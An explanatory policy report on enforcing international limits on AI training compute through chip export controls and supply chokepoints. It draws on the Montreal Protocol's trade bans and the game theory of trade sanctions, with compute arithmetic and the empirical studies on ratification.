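# Trade Restrictions and Chip-Supply Chokepoints as a Means of Enforcing Limits on AI Computing Power

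## What does it mean to enforce a compute limit through trade?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on compute, such as a cap on the size of a training run, the size of a chip cluster, or the number of chips an actor may hold. Several groups of researchers have proposed international limits because they fear that AI systems much stronger than today's could cause a catastrophe. No such limit exists. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations.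 Developers who perform those duties may still train a model of any size.

An international compute limit would need some way to restrain states that do not want it. One way is to create an agency that can inspect and punish them, and another is to restrict trade. A handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips and the machines that print them, and the states that host those companies could block sales to anyone outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, restricted trade with non-members in a similar way. A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers and substitutes that whoever controls it can deny others the final product. A supplier state is a state with legal control over a chokepoint in AI chip production.

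States that have joined the agreement are parties, and all others are non-parties. Most non-parties would matter little because they own no large data centres. A holdout is a non-party that could exceed the limit. A lower limit means more holdouts, because more states own enough chips to exceed it.

Ansari gives three reasons why proposals target compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Operations can be counted. Sellers can also withhold chips from a buyer, which is hard to do with a published algorithm. Enforcement through trade relies mostly on this ability to withhold chips.

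### How to measure compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. A training run uses some total number of FLOP, while a chip has a speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A limit can cap either the total or the speed.

US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). The formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a text from the US export-control office, is:

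TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing that by 16 gives its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 990 trillion FLOP/s.

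Analysts often add up stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. The correction can be large. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips that Google designs, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. Peak speeds are specifications on paper, and real performance is lower.

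A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 per cent of the peak, a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) comes to 9.9 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the European threshold.

The same arithmetic shows how long clusters of different sizes need to reach a given total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the ceilings in draft agreements lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

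| Cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | 39 days | 13 months | 107 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

These times assume 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of the same chip and so roughly halves every time in the table. A limit written in FLOP therefore has to specify the bit length. TPP avoids this problem because the shorter bit length cancels out the higher speed.

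### What withholding chips can reach

A limit on a training run caps the number of operations used to train one model. A limit on a cluster caps its total speed or the number of chips in it. A 2023 US executive order applied a reporting rule of this type to clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s), until the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A limit on a national stock caps the total number of AI chips in one country.

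Of these, trade directly affects only the stock. A supplier decides how many new chips a country gets, but the owner decides how to wire them together and how long to run them. A small stock still rules out a large cluster and makes a large training run slow. On the assumptions above, suppliers must keep a holdout's stock below about 800 H100s if a 10²⁵ run is to take more than a year. For a 10²⁷ run, the figure is about 80,000. Trade restrictions can therefore enforce a high compute limit far more easily than a low one. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that wants to halt production of training-capable chips estimate that going significantly beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips, for months or years. They are arguing for their own plan, but the bottom row of the table is consistent with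 their estimate.

Chips that a holdout already owns are harder to limit through trade. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, and earlier generations stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from Epoch AI's figures, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. If these are H100-equivalents, as seems likely, and if all of them could work on one run, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under a month. China would still lose ground quickly under a supply cut, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone. But a compute limit is a fixed number, so a state can fall far behind its rivals and remain well able to break it.

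The chips in a cluster also don't have to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but they show why a rule that counts chips at a single site is easy to get around. Developers can also rent chips abroad instead of owning them.

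A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close both gaps. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that linked data centres count together towards the threshold, and that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. The top row of the table shows this threshold, which equals about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

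### Finding a breach and answering it

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as the processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. For a limit on training runs, they describe a kind of bookkeeping in which a data centre's operator accounts for the hours its chips have worked and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Enforcement means penalising a breach or making it impossible. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their scope, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what happens after somebody detects a violation. Trade restrictions are one possible response. They can also come earlier and keep a would-be violator from getting the chips.

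The verification needed to enforce a limit through trade depends on whom suppliers cut off. They need evidence of cheating to punish a party to the agreement, but they only need to know who has joined to refuse all non-parties. This reduction in verification work grows over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. That search is still difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten read a single open study as showing that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size passes 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Scher and Thiergart see a further benefit in export controls, because if the controls keep chips in few countries, fewer governments have to take part in verification.

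A compute limit can be enforced by a central body or by states acting separately. A central body is an international organisation with its own authority to inspect, find violations or order penalties. Proposals for AI often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under decentralized enforcement, states act through their own laws and customs services, without orders from such a body. They may well agree on common lists of goods and holdouts, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, whom to prosecute and when to make an exception.

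The decentralized version is politically attractive at present. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected any centralized international control of AI, according to the Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Twenty countries and the European Union signed a call for human control over AI, possibly through a global oversight body, but the United States, China and India did not.

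Existing US export controls show what the legal mechanisms look like, but they do not enforce a compute limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the November rule's purpose as protecting US national security while promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. American developers face no ceiling on compute. Under an international compute limit, a supplier state would have to restrain its own companies as well as its customers.

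### Denial and coercion

A state that imposes or threatens a restriction on chips (the sender) may be seeking denial or coercion. Denial leaves the target without the means to break the limit, whatever it wants. Coercion uses the restriction, or the threat of it, to make the target change its policy, for instance by joining the agreement or shutting down a cluster. One measure can combine both. The licence requirement in the November rule is denial, aimed at Chinese companies. According to The Vanguard USA, the US Commerce Department also said that it would look out for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or by blacklisting firms, which is a coercive threat against third countries.

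Denial succeeds if the compute that the target obtains by purchase, smuggling, rental or domestic production is too little for a run above the ceiling. It can succeed even if the target's government opposes the embargo and spends heavily on breaking it. This standard is hard to meet. Ten thousand H100s are about 0.05 per cent of the world's 20.2 million chips. An export-control system that let through only that many would fail under a 10²⁴ ceiling, even though it would look excellent by most measures.

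Judging whether a restriction worked as coercion requires evidence that the target changed its policy and would not have done so anyway. A leak of 10,000 chips hardly weakens the pressure if the target's companies wanted a million. An embargo can deprive a country of chips and still fail completely as coercion if its government prefers to go without. Success is also harder to measure from past cases, because when a threat works well the target gives in before the sender imposes anything, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out some of the successes.

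Coercion and denial can conflict. Coercion requires a believable promise that supply will resume once the target complies. But chips last for years, and a supplier cannot easily take them back if the target later stops complying. A threat announced in advance also gives the target time to stockpile, which weakens denial.

### Four ways to fail

The central question is how far supplier states can enforce a compute limit by controlling trade, without a central body. This arrangement could fail at four points.

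Supplier states may disagree about whether to restrict exports. Where a stage of production has a single supplier, as with the Dutch firm ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, one government can cut off supply by blocking exports. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in AI chips, comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so South Korea and the United States would both have to block exports. Each restriction means lost sales for the supplier, and a country that keeps exporting gains more when the others refuse.

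Chips may reach unlicensed users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. The added requirements amount to an admission that the earlier controls had weak spots, but they don't show how many chips got through.

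Targets of trade restrictions may find substitutes for the chips they can't buy. A data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on chips from the Chinese firm Huawei has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a wide gap for a company competing at the frontier, but a holdout needs only enough capacity to exceed the compute limit.

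Finally, states may reject the arrangement as illegitimate, because the suppliers would decide who else may have chips while keeping and using chips themselves. Ansari expects many states to refuse remote off-switches in AI chips, because whoever controlled the switch would gain geopolitical leverage over everyone else. States could object to the power to withhold chips for the same reason. A government that considers the rules illegitimate has little reason to join, or to stop smuggled chips at its ports.

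## Did the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions work?

The Montreal Protocol gave reluctant governments a reason to join by cutting outsiders off from trade in the chemicals it covered. These chemicals destroy stratospheric ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that states were tempted to free-ride because an emission does the same damage wherever it occurs, and every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps protect it. A state outside the treaty could leave the cuts to others, and its factories could take over the customers of factories that had closed in member countries.

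The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. At later meetings, the parties agreed that developed countries would phase these CFCs out completely by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the Protocol, and legal CFC use has almost ended. Most scholars count the treaty as a success, but it is much less clear how much its trade bans contributed.

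### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) governs trade with non-parties. Paragraph 1 required each party to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons (chemicals for fighting fires) from non-parties from 1 January 1990. Paragraph 2 required a ban on exports to non-parties from 1 January 1993. The import ban hurt non-parties that made the chemicals, and the export ban hurt those that bought them. Amendments added similar bans for later groups of chemicals. For HCFCs, a less harmful replacement for CFCs, both bans began only in 2004.

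An accounting rule in Article 3 also discouraged exports to non-parties. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 parties have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a party makes 100 tonnes, sells 20 of them to a non-party and imports nothing. Its consumption was 80 tonnes under the old rule and is 100 under the new one. If its cap is 80, every tonne it sells to a non-party leaves one tonne less for users at home. The OECD describes the rule as a way to make exporting countries persuade their customers to join. The rule mattered most for chemicals such as HCFCs, which parties could still sell to non-parties for years after 1993.

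Paragraph 3 extended the import ban to products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The parties were to draw up a list of these products, and each party that did not object to the list then had a year to ban their import. A country outside the protocol that exported appliances therefore risked losing those sales as well as its chemical exports.

Paragraph 4 addressed products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties gave themselves until 1 January 1994 to decide whether a ban on importing such products was feasible. In 1993 they concluded that it was not, and the treaty's annexes contain no list of such products. A clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used, so customs officers would have had to rely on the exporter's paperwork.

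Paragraphs 5 and 6 address non-parties' ability to make the chemicals themselves. Parties must discourage exports of production technology to non-parties "to the fullest practicable extent", and they may not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of plants and equipment that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. These duties are weaker than the bans on trade in the chemicals, because a government could meet them and still let a private firm sell a CFC plant to a non-party. Paragraph 7 exempts technology for recycling the chemicals, destroying them or developing alternatives.

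Paragraph 8 of Article 4 allows trade with a non-party if it submits the same data as members do and a Meeting of the Parties finds it in full compliance with the phase-out schedules and with Article 4 itself. The exempted state therefore has to refuse trade with other non-parties too. Because of this exemption, the bans target a state's conduct rather than its refusal to sign. This is also relevant to whether the bans are lawful under world trade rules.

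Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A government that had ratified the 1987 treaty but not the 1990 London Amendment could trade CFCs with members, but not methyl chloroform, a solvent the amendment added. States that stayed out of a new amendment therefore risked trade restrictions on the chemicals it added.

Trade among members had few restrictions at first. Article 4B, which the parties added in 1997, requires every party to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, including used, recycled and reclaimed ones. The licensing duty began on 1 January 2000 at the earliest, and developing countries could delay it until 2005 for some chemicals. Under Article 4A, a party that fails to stop production on time must ban exports of its used and recycled stocks, except those sent for destruction.

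### Who applied the bans and who judged compliance

National governments enforced the restrictions by writing the bans into their own law, issuing licences and having customs officers stop banned shipments. The Protocol has no inspectors who could board a ship or search a factory, and governments report their own production and trade figures.

Governments judged each other's figures jointly, however. Each party reports on its licensing system to the Protocol's Secretariat, which passes the information to an Implementation Committee of party representatives. The committee also examines the yearly data and makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, the conference of all members. The Meeting decides on non-compliance and on exemptions for non-parties. It can offer a party help, issue a caution or suspend the party's rights under the treaty, which would expose it to the same trade bans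 as a non-party. No party had been suspended by 2022, according to *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023).

The Meeting also has unusual power over the rules. Under the "adjustments" procedure, two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list. The change binds every party six months later, even those that voted against it. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) calls it astonishing that scholars have paid so little attention to this procedure.

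The Protocol is therefore only a partial precedent for enforcement without a central body. Each country blocked trade at its own border, but a common institution decided which countries to block. Paragraph 8 could hardly have worked without that institution, because if each exporter had judged for itself whether a non-party complied in practice, the most lenient exporter would have set the standard. A compute agreement would face the same problem with a state that refuses to sign but keeps its data centres below the ceiling.

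### Did the bans bring states in?

The Protocol had 170 parties by September 1999, according to DeSombre, but this does not show that states joined because of its trade bans, set out in Article 4. There is no version of the Protocol without the bans for comparison, and every outsider faced the same threat at the same time. The economist Scott Barrett models the bans as a threat that parties need not carry out if it works, which makes its effect even harder to observe.

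The timing of ratification is ambiguous evidence. Lundberg and colleagues report that developed countries took 4.67 years on average to ratify the original Protocol and developing countries 6.93 years. Counted from the signing in September 1987, the average developing country joined in about August 1994, a year and a half after the export ban began. The loss of supplies may have persuaded the latecomers, but a threat that governments took seriously should have brought more of them in before the ban. A few states also took decades to ratify, which raises the average and makes it a less reliable guide to when most countries joined.

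Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested whether governments' decisions to ratify the protocol depended on one another. They used a correlated probit model, which estimates the probability that each country would ratify while allowing for that dependence. They rejected free riding as a motive for staying out, found little evidence that a country's largest trading partners influenced its choice, and concluded that most nations acted without regard to what others did.

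This result is some evidence against the effectiveness of the trade bans. A ban hurts an outsider more as more of its trading partners join, so their decisions should have influenced its own. But a country's largest trading partners may not have been its CFC suppliers. Governments may also have expected early on that nearly everyone would join. In that case, the threat would have affected them all at once, without any of them waiting to see what a particular partner did, and the test would have missed the effect.

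Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, analyzes when countries ratified, not just whether they did. In the model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Each new member gives the rest a reason to wait if members' actions mostly benefit outsiders, but a reason to join sooner if those actions mostly benefit other members. Wagner estimates the direction and strength of this interaction from the ratification dates, then simulates how ratification would have gone under different conditions.

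The method can distinguish free riding from a bandwagon, which a simple count of members cannot. It is less useful for identifying what causes a bandwagon. Trade bans would produce one, but so would substitutes that get cheaper as more countries buy them, or embarrassment at being among the last to sign. To attribute a bandwagon to the bans, a researcher has to assume their effect in the model or compare countries that were exposed to them to different degrees.

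Lundberg and colleagues come closer to measuring exposure. They counted the regional trade agreements to which each country belonged, and how many clauses on ozone chemicals those agreements contained. A country with more trade agreements has more trade to lose from a quarrel over ozone. They then estimated a hazard model, which gives the rate at which countries that have not yet ratified an amendment do so in a given year:

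λ(t) = γ₀(t) × exp(β₁ × agreements + β₂ × ozone clauses + controls)

Here γ₀(t) is the baseline rate in year t. The controls are a country's income group, region and developed or developing status. A positive β₁ means that countries with more trade agreements ratify sooner. The second method is a Poisson regression that also removes all fixed differences between countries. The table gives the resulting increases in the probability of ratification in a given year, with ranges from the lower to the higher of the two methods' estimates.

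| Amendment | Effect of trade agreements | Additional effect of ozone clauses |
|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

All the estimates are positive, as one would expect if governments ratified to protect their trade, but the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the method. The study also leaves out the original 1987 Protocol, because most countries had joined it before trade agreements with ozone clauses existed. The first such clauses date from 1994, so even for the London and Copenhagen amendments, the clauses can only have influenced countries that had not yet ratified by then.

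Another explanation is that some governments are quick to sign treaties of all kinds. Moreira (2022), in *Comments on*, a conference critique of an earlier draft, warned that the hazard model is open to such omitted variables. The Poisson regression controls for those that stay constant, but not for a change of government that leads to both a trade deal and a ratification. Moreira also doubted that the clauses have much force. The clause between Chile and Central America only provides that Protocol obligations prevail if the two treaties conflict, and does not require any country to ratify.

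The same team tested whether trade agreements change how much of the chemicals countries use after joining the Protocol. After a country signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, its CFC use rose relative to the Protocol's targets by about 980 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage, although the average country stayed below its target. Agreements with a clause reversed the increase. This suggests that trade pressure also works on members, but the result depends on how the agreements are dated. *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports a clause effect of −1.40 on its measure of CFC use when agreements are counted from signing. When they are counted from entry into force, the effect shrinks to −0.22, with a standard error of 0.30, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Clauses enforceable through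 dispute settlement also worked no better for CFCs than clauses that were not. The team's explanation is that most countries were already within their limits, so the threat of a dispute gave them no reason to cut further.

The broadest comparison, *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, covers 647 environmental treaties. Consistent with the trade-agreement study, it finds that treaties with restrictive trade provisions tend to gain more amendments and more new members. It argues that firms in non-party states press their governments to join. Unlike studies of the Montreal Protocol alone, it can compare treaties with and without trade restrictions. But negotiators choose which treaties include such provisions, and they may choose ones that already have strong support.

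Together, the studies make it plausible that trade pressure sped up ratification, but none isolates the effect of Article 4 or supports an estimate of how many states joined because of it.

### Money, time and substitutes

Developing countries had other reasons to join. Article 5 let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person delay meeting the limits by ten years. Developed countries could also produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits to supply them. A poor country that joined could therefore keep buying CFCs for years, while one that stayed out lost its legal suppliers in member countries in 1993. The bans look more powerful than they would have been alone, because joining demanded so little of developing countries.

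In 1990 the parties also set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers costs that developing countries incur in switching to other chemicals. Article 5 states that these countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the money and on technology transfer. If the money falls short, a country can notify the Secretariat, which pauses the non-compliance procedure until the parties have met to discuss the case. The Fund's 14-state Executive Committee controlled its spending. DeSombre recounts that at its third meeting the Committee rejected every work programme that the implementing agencies put forward, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

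China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed on the Fund and before the export ban began. The two governments may have held out for money, or they may have wanted to join before their supplies stopped. The London meeting of 1990 created the Fund and also extended the trade bans to more chemicals, so the dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

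Substitutes made the cuts affordable for everyone. In 1987 US companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on them. Industry representatives insisted that no economical alternative existed, but the OECD cites case studies in which many US industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. The treaty was partly responsible. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* presents evidence that the Protocol increased research and invention on alternatives, which firms had a reason to develop once they could see that the market for CFCs would close.

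The largest producers also had something to gain. The US firm DuPont announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. DeSombre explains that US companies expected strict rules at home in any case and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Firms developing substitutes would also profit if other countries had to buy those substitutes. These interests explain much of why the United States backed the treaty. The trade bans, the grace period and the Fund are more likely explanations for why a country with no chemical industry would join.

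### Smuggled CFCs and secret production

Both of the Protocol's best-known enforcement failures happened inside the treaty, where the bans on trade with non-parties did not apply.

A black market in CFCs emerged in the 1990s. Developed countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, but producers in developing countries could continue until 2010, so CFCs were still cheap and legal in some countries after they became scarce in others. DeSombre attributes the smuggling partly to how individual states chose to implement the agreement. The United States, for example, taxed CFCs heavily, which encouraged firms to switch but also made smuggling more profitable. Because recycled CFCs remained legal, smugglers could label new material as recycled and send it through customs openly. The parties responded with the licensing system of Article 4B, which also covers used and recycled chemicals and so applies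 to shipments labeled this way. DeSombre thought the black market would probably not be fatal to the treaty.

The other failure came to light in 2018, when atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising for several years, even though official figures showed that production had practically ended in 2010. Because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, a few remote stations were enough to show that someone was making it again, but not who. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from downwind stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

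China was a party to the Protocol, but the data it reported had not revealed the problem. After the emissions were exposed, the Chinese government inspected factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen steeply. The parties never suspended China's trading rights, and the possibility of trade penalties played at most a background role.

The order of events matters for compute limits. Independent measurements revealed the violation, and national enforcement followed. The violation did not appear in the self-reported data on which the Implementation Committee relied, and without the monitoring stations, the secret production might have continued for many more years.

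### How AI chips compare with ozone chemicals

Like CFCs, AI chips are physical goods that cross borders, so customs services can control both with tools such as licences and lists of approved buyers. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced ones. Advanced chips are easier to withhold than CFCs in one respect, because nobody can make them in a hidden workshop. CFCs are fairly simple to make, and hidden factories in China could produce enough to alter the global atmosphere.

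However, a supply cut would take longer to hurt countries that already own AI chips. Countries outside the Protocol soon needed more CFCs because refrigerators leaked them and factories used them up, but chips don't need refilling. Supplier states would also have to restrict a trade they intend to keep. The Protocol aimed to end CFC production altogether, so almost any new shipment was suspicious once the last grace period had expired. Under a compute limit, parties would keep buying chips for permitted uses indefinitely. Smuggled chips would look exactly like legal ones, as smuggled CFCs did when the black market for them flourished.

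Substitutes also made the Montreal Protocol cheap to obey, but they would make a chip embargo easier to defy. Countries could comply with the Protocol and keep their refrigerators cold by replacing CFCs with another refrigerant. If a holdout replaces Nvidia chips with its own, it can break the compute limit despite the embargo. Chip companies also have less reason to want a global limit than DuPont did, because DuPont had a replacement product to sell and they don't.

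Ozone loss depends on total emissions over decades, so a few thousand tonnes of smuggled CFCs delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not reverse it. A compute limit, however, fails if one actor gathers enough chips for a single forbidden training run. Violations are also harder to detect, because computation releases no gas that stations abroad could measure, and satellite images of a data centre do not show what its chips are doing.

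A ban on AI services from a holdout that had trained its model above the ceiling would closely resemble the Protocol's abandoned paragraph 4. Like the circuit board cleaned with CFCs, the service would be made with excess compute but contain none of it. An importer who receives only the model's answers can't reliably work out how many operations went into training it.

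## When does a threat to stop trade make states join?

The economist Scott Barrett worked out the theory behind trade bans like the Montreal Protocol's in a 1997 paper, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. He found that a credible threat to stop trade with outsiders can sustain full cooperation, even if every state would otherwise leave the work to others. The threat is weak while members are few, so the agreement also needs a minimum participation clause, under which obligations and sanctions start only once enough states have joined. If the clause works, every state joins and no state has to stop trading.

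Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) explain in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that states can use trade to put pressure on other states because it takes place between pairs of states. If one state raises a trade barrier, its partner can raise one in return. States can't retaliate in kind against a state that neglects the ozone layer, because damaging the ozone layer would hurt everyone.

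### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equal states are considering an agreement. A state loses 6 by joining, net of any benefit from its own restraint. Each member's restraint is worth 1 to every other state, whether or not that state has joined. Members refuse to trade with outsiders, so a member also loses 1 for each outsider, and an outsider loses 1 for each member.

Now take a state that expects k of the other nine to join. If it joins, it pays 6 and loses its trade with the 9 − k outsiders. If it stays out, it loses its trade with the k members. It enjoys the others' restraint either way, so that benefit cancels out. The gain from joining is:

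−6 − (9 − k) + k = 2k − 15

The gain from joining is −1 with seven other members and 1 with eight, so a state joins only if at least eight others have joined.

Nobody joining and everybody joining are both stable outcomes. A state that joined alone would lose 15, and a state that left a complete agreement would lose 3. Every state prefers the complete agreement, which gives each 9 − 6 = 3 instead of nothing, but no state can bring it about alone. Without the trade ban, a state would lose 6 by joining, whatever the others did, and only nobody joining would be stable.

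The tipping point is the number of other states that must join before a state does better by joining too. Barrett and Dannenberg's general formula puts it at half the number of other states, plus the cost of joining divided by twice the trade loss per partner. Here that is 9/2 + 6/2 = 7.5. If the ban covered more trade and the loss per partner rose to 2, the tipping point would fall to 6. It would always stay above 4.5, because a larger trade loss shrinks only the second term and never reduces it to zero. A state that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as to stay out expects 4.5 of them to join, so it will find it safer to stay out.

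### A clause that makes signing safe

A minimum participation clause removes this risk. Suppose the treaty takes effect only once nine states have signed. If fewer than eight others sign, a state that has signed has no obligations and loses no trade. If eight or more others sign, it is better off in the treaty than outside it.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. The students repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a shared benefit, and could vote to link contributions to trade. Under the link, contributors and non-contributors lost their gains from trading with each other. In some groups, one vote was enough to start the link, and it committed nobody to contributing. In others, the link needed as many votes as the tipping point required (three or four out of five), and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute.

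The clause made the most difference when trade was worth little compared with free riding. All 20 groups without the clause tried the link, but fewer than half coordinated. With the clause, three-quarters of the groups tried the link, and all of those succeeded. After failing to coordinate, groups without the clause failed again or gave up on the link in 15 of 18 cases.

In some other groups, the link started only if a majority voted for it, but players who had voted for it could still choose not to contribute. These groups did no better than those in which one vote was enough. Groups did better when players were assured that the others would contribute, so a declaration of support by many governments would be a poor substitute for a binding treaty. Because the players were equal and knew every payoff in advance, the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how likely it is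 to succeed among real governments.

The clause can delay cooperation. In the first vote, when trade was worth little, only 40 per cent of the groups with the clause started the link, compared with all of the groups without it. If a compute agreement needed nine signatures, every state could keep training models of any size until the ninth state signed. States may also choose a low threshold. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model governments that set the threshold themselves, and only some states join the resulting treaty. Such a treaty could still enforce a compute limit if no state outside it had enough chips to exceed the limit.

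### Would members carry out the threat?

A threat to stop trade is credible only if the states making it would prefer to carry it out when the time comes. The ten-state example assumes that members will carry it out. But if nine states have joined and the tenth will never join, the ban lowers each member's payoff by 1 and brings no benefit. Members would rather drop the ban, and an outsider that foresees this has no reason to join.

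*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that leakage, the movement of production from countries that restrict it to countries that don't, made the threat credible in the case of ozone. Shutting out foreign CFCs protected both members' own firms and the ozone layer, so the ban was worth imposing even if it drew in no new members. Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions, although the export ban was already in force when some developing countries joined. Coastal states had a similar reason to enforce the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, and were glad to turn away tankers that might pollute their shores. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz, 2024) reports that over 99 per cent of oil now travels in ships that meet the treaty's standards.

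Members of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could suspend a cheating state's right to trade emission permits, but they had less reason to use this penalty. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits for buyers, and suspending a large buyer would lower it for sellers. Either way, Barrett points out, some states that had kept the rules would suffer. He contrasts this with the US steel tariffs of 2002, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

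A state that refuses to sell chips loses revenue, but it also keeps them from a buyer that might break the limit. If it fears a breach, it has its own reason to carry out the threat, much as members of the ozone treaty did. It has no such reason when the customer is a small state that could never come near the limit, since refusing to sell then loses revenue without making anyone safer. The threat is therefore most believable against holdouts that could break the limit, unless the holdout is also the supplier's best customer.

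### When outsiders retaliate

Much of the later research concerns tariffs, which can hurt only one side. A large importer that taxes foreign goods can push down their price and gain overall, as long as no other country retaliates. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax imports from outsiders, and he assumed all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that this promise isn't credible, because an outsider facing tariffs does best by imposing some itself. The assumption makes states look more willing to join than they are. In the ten-state example, if stopping trade hurt only the outsider, a state would join once seven others had, instead of eight.

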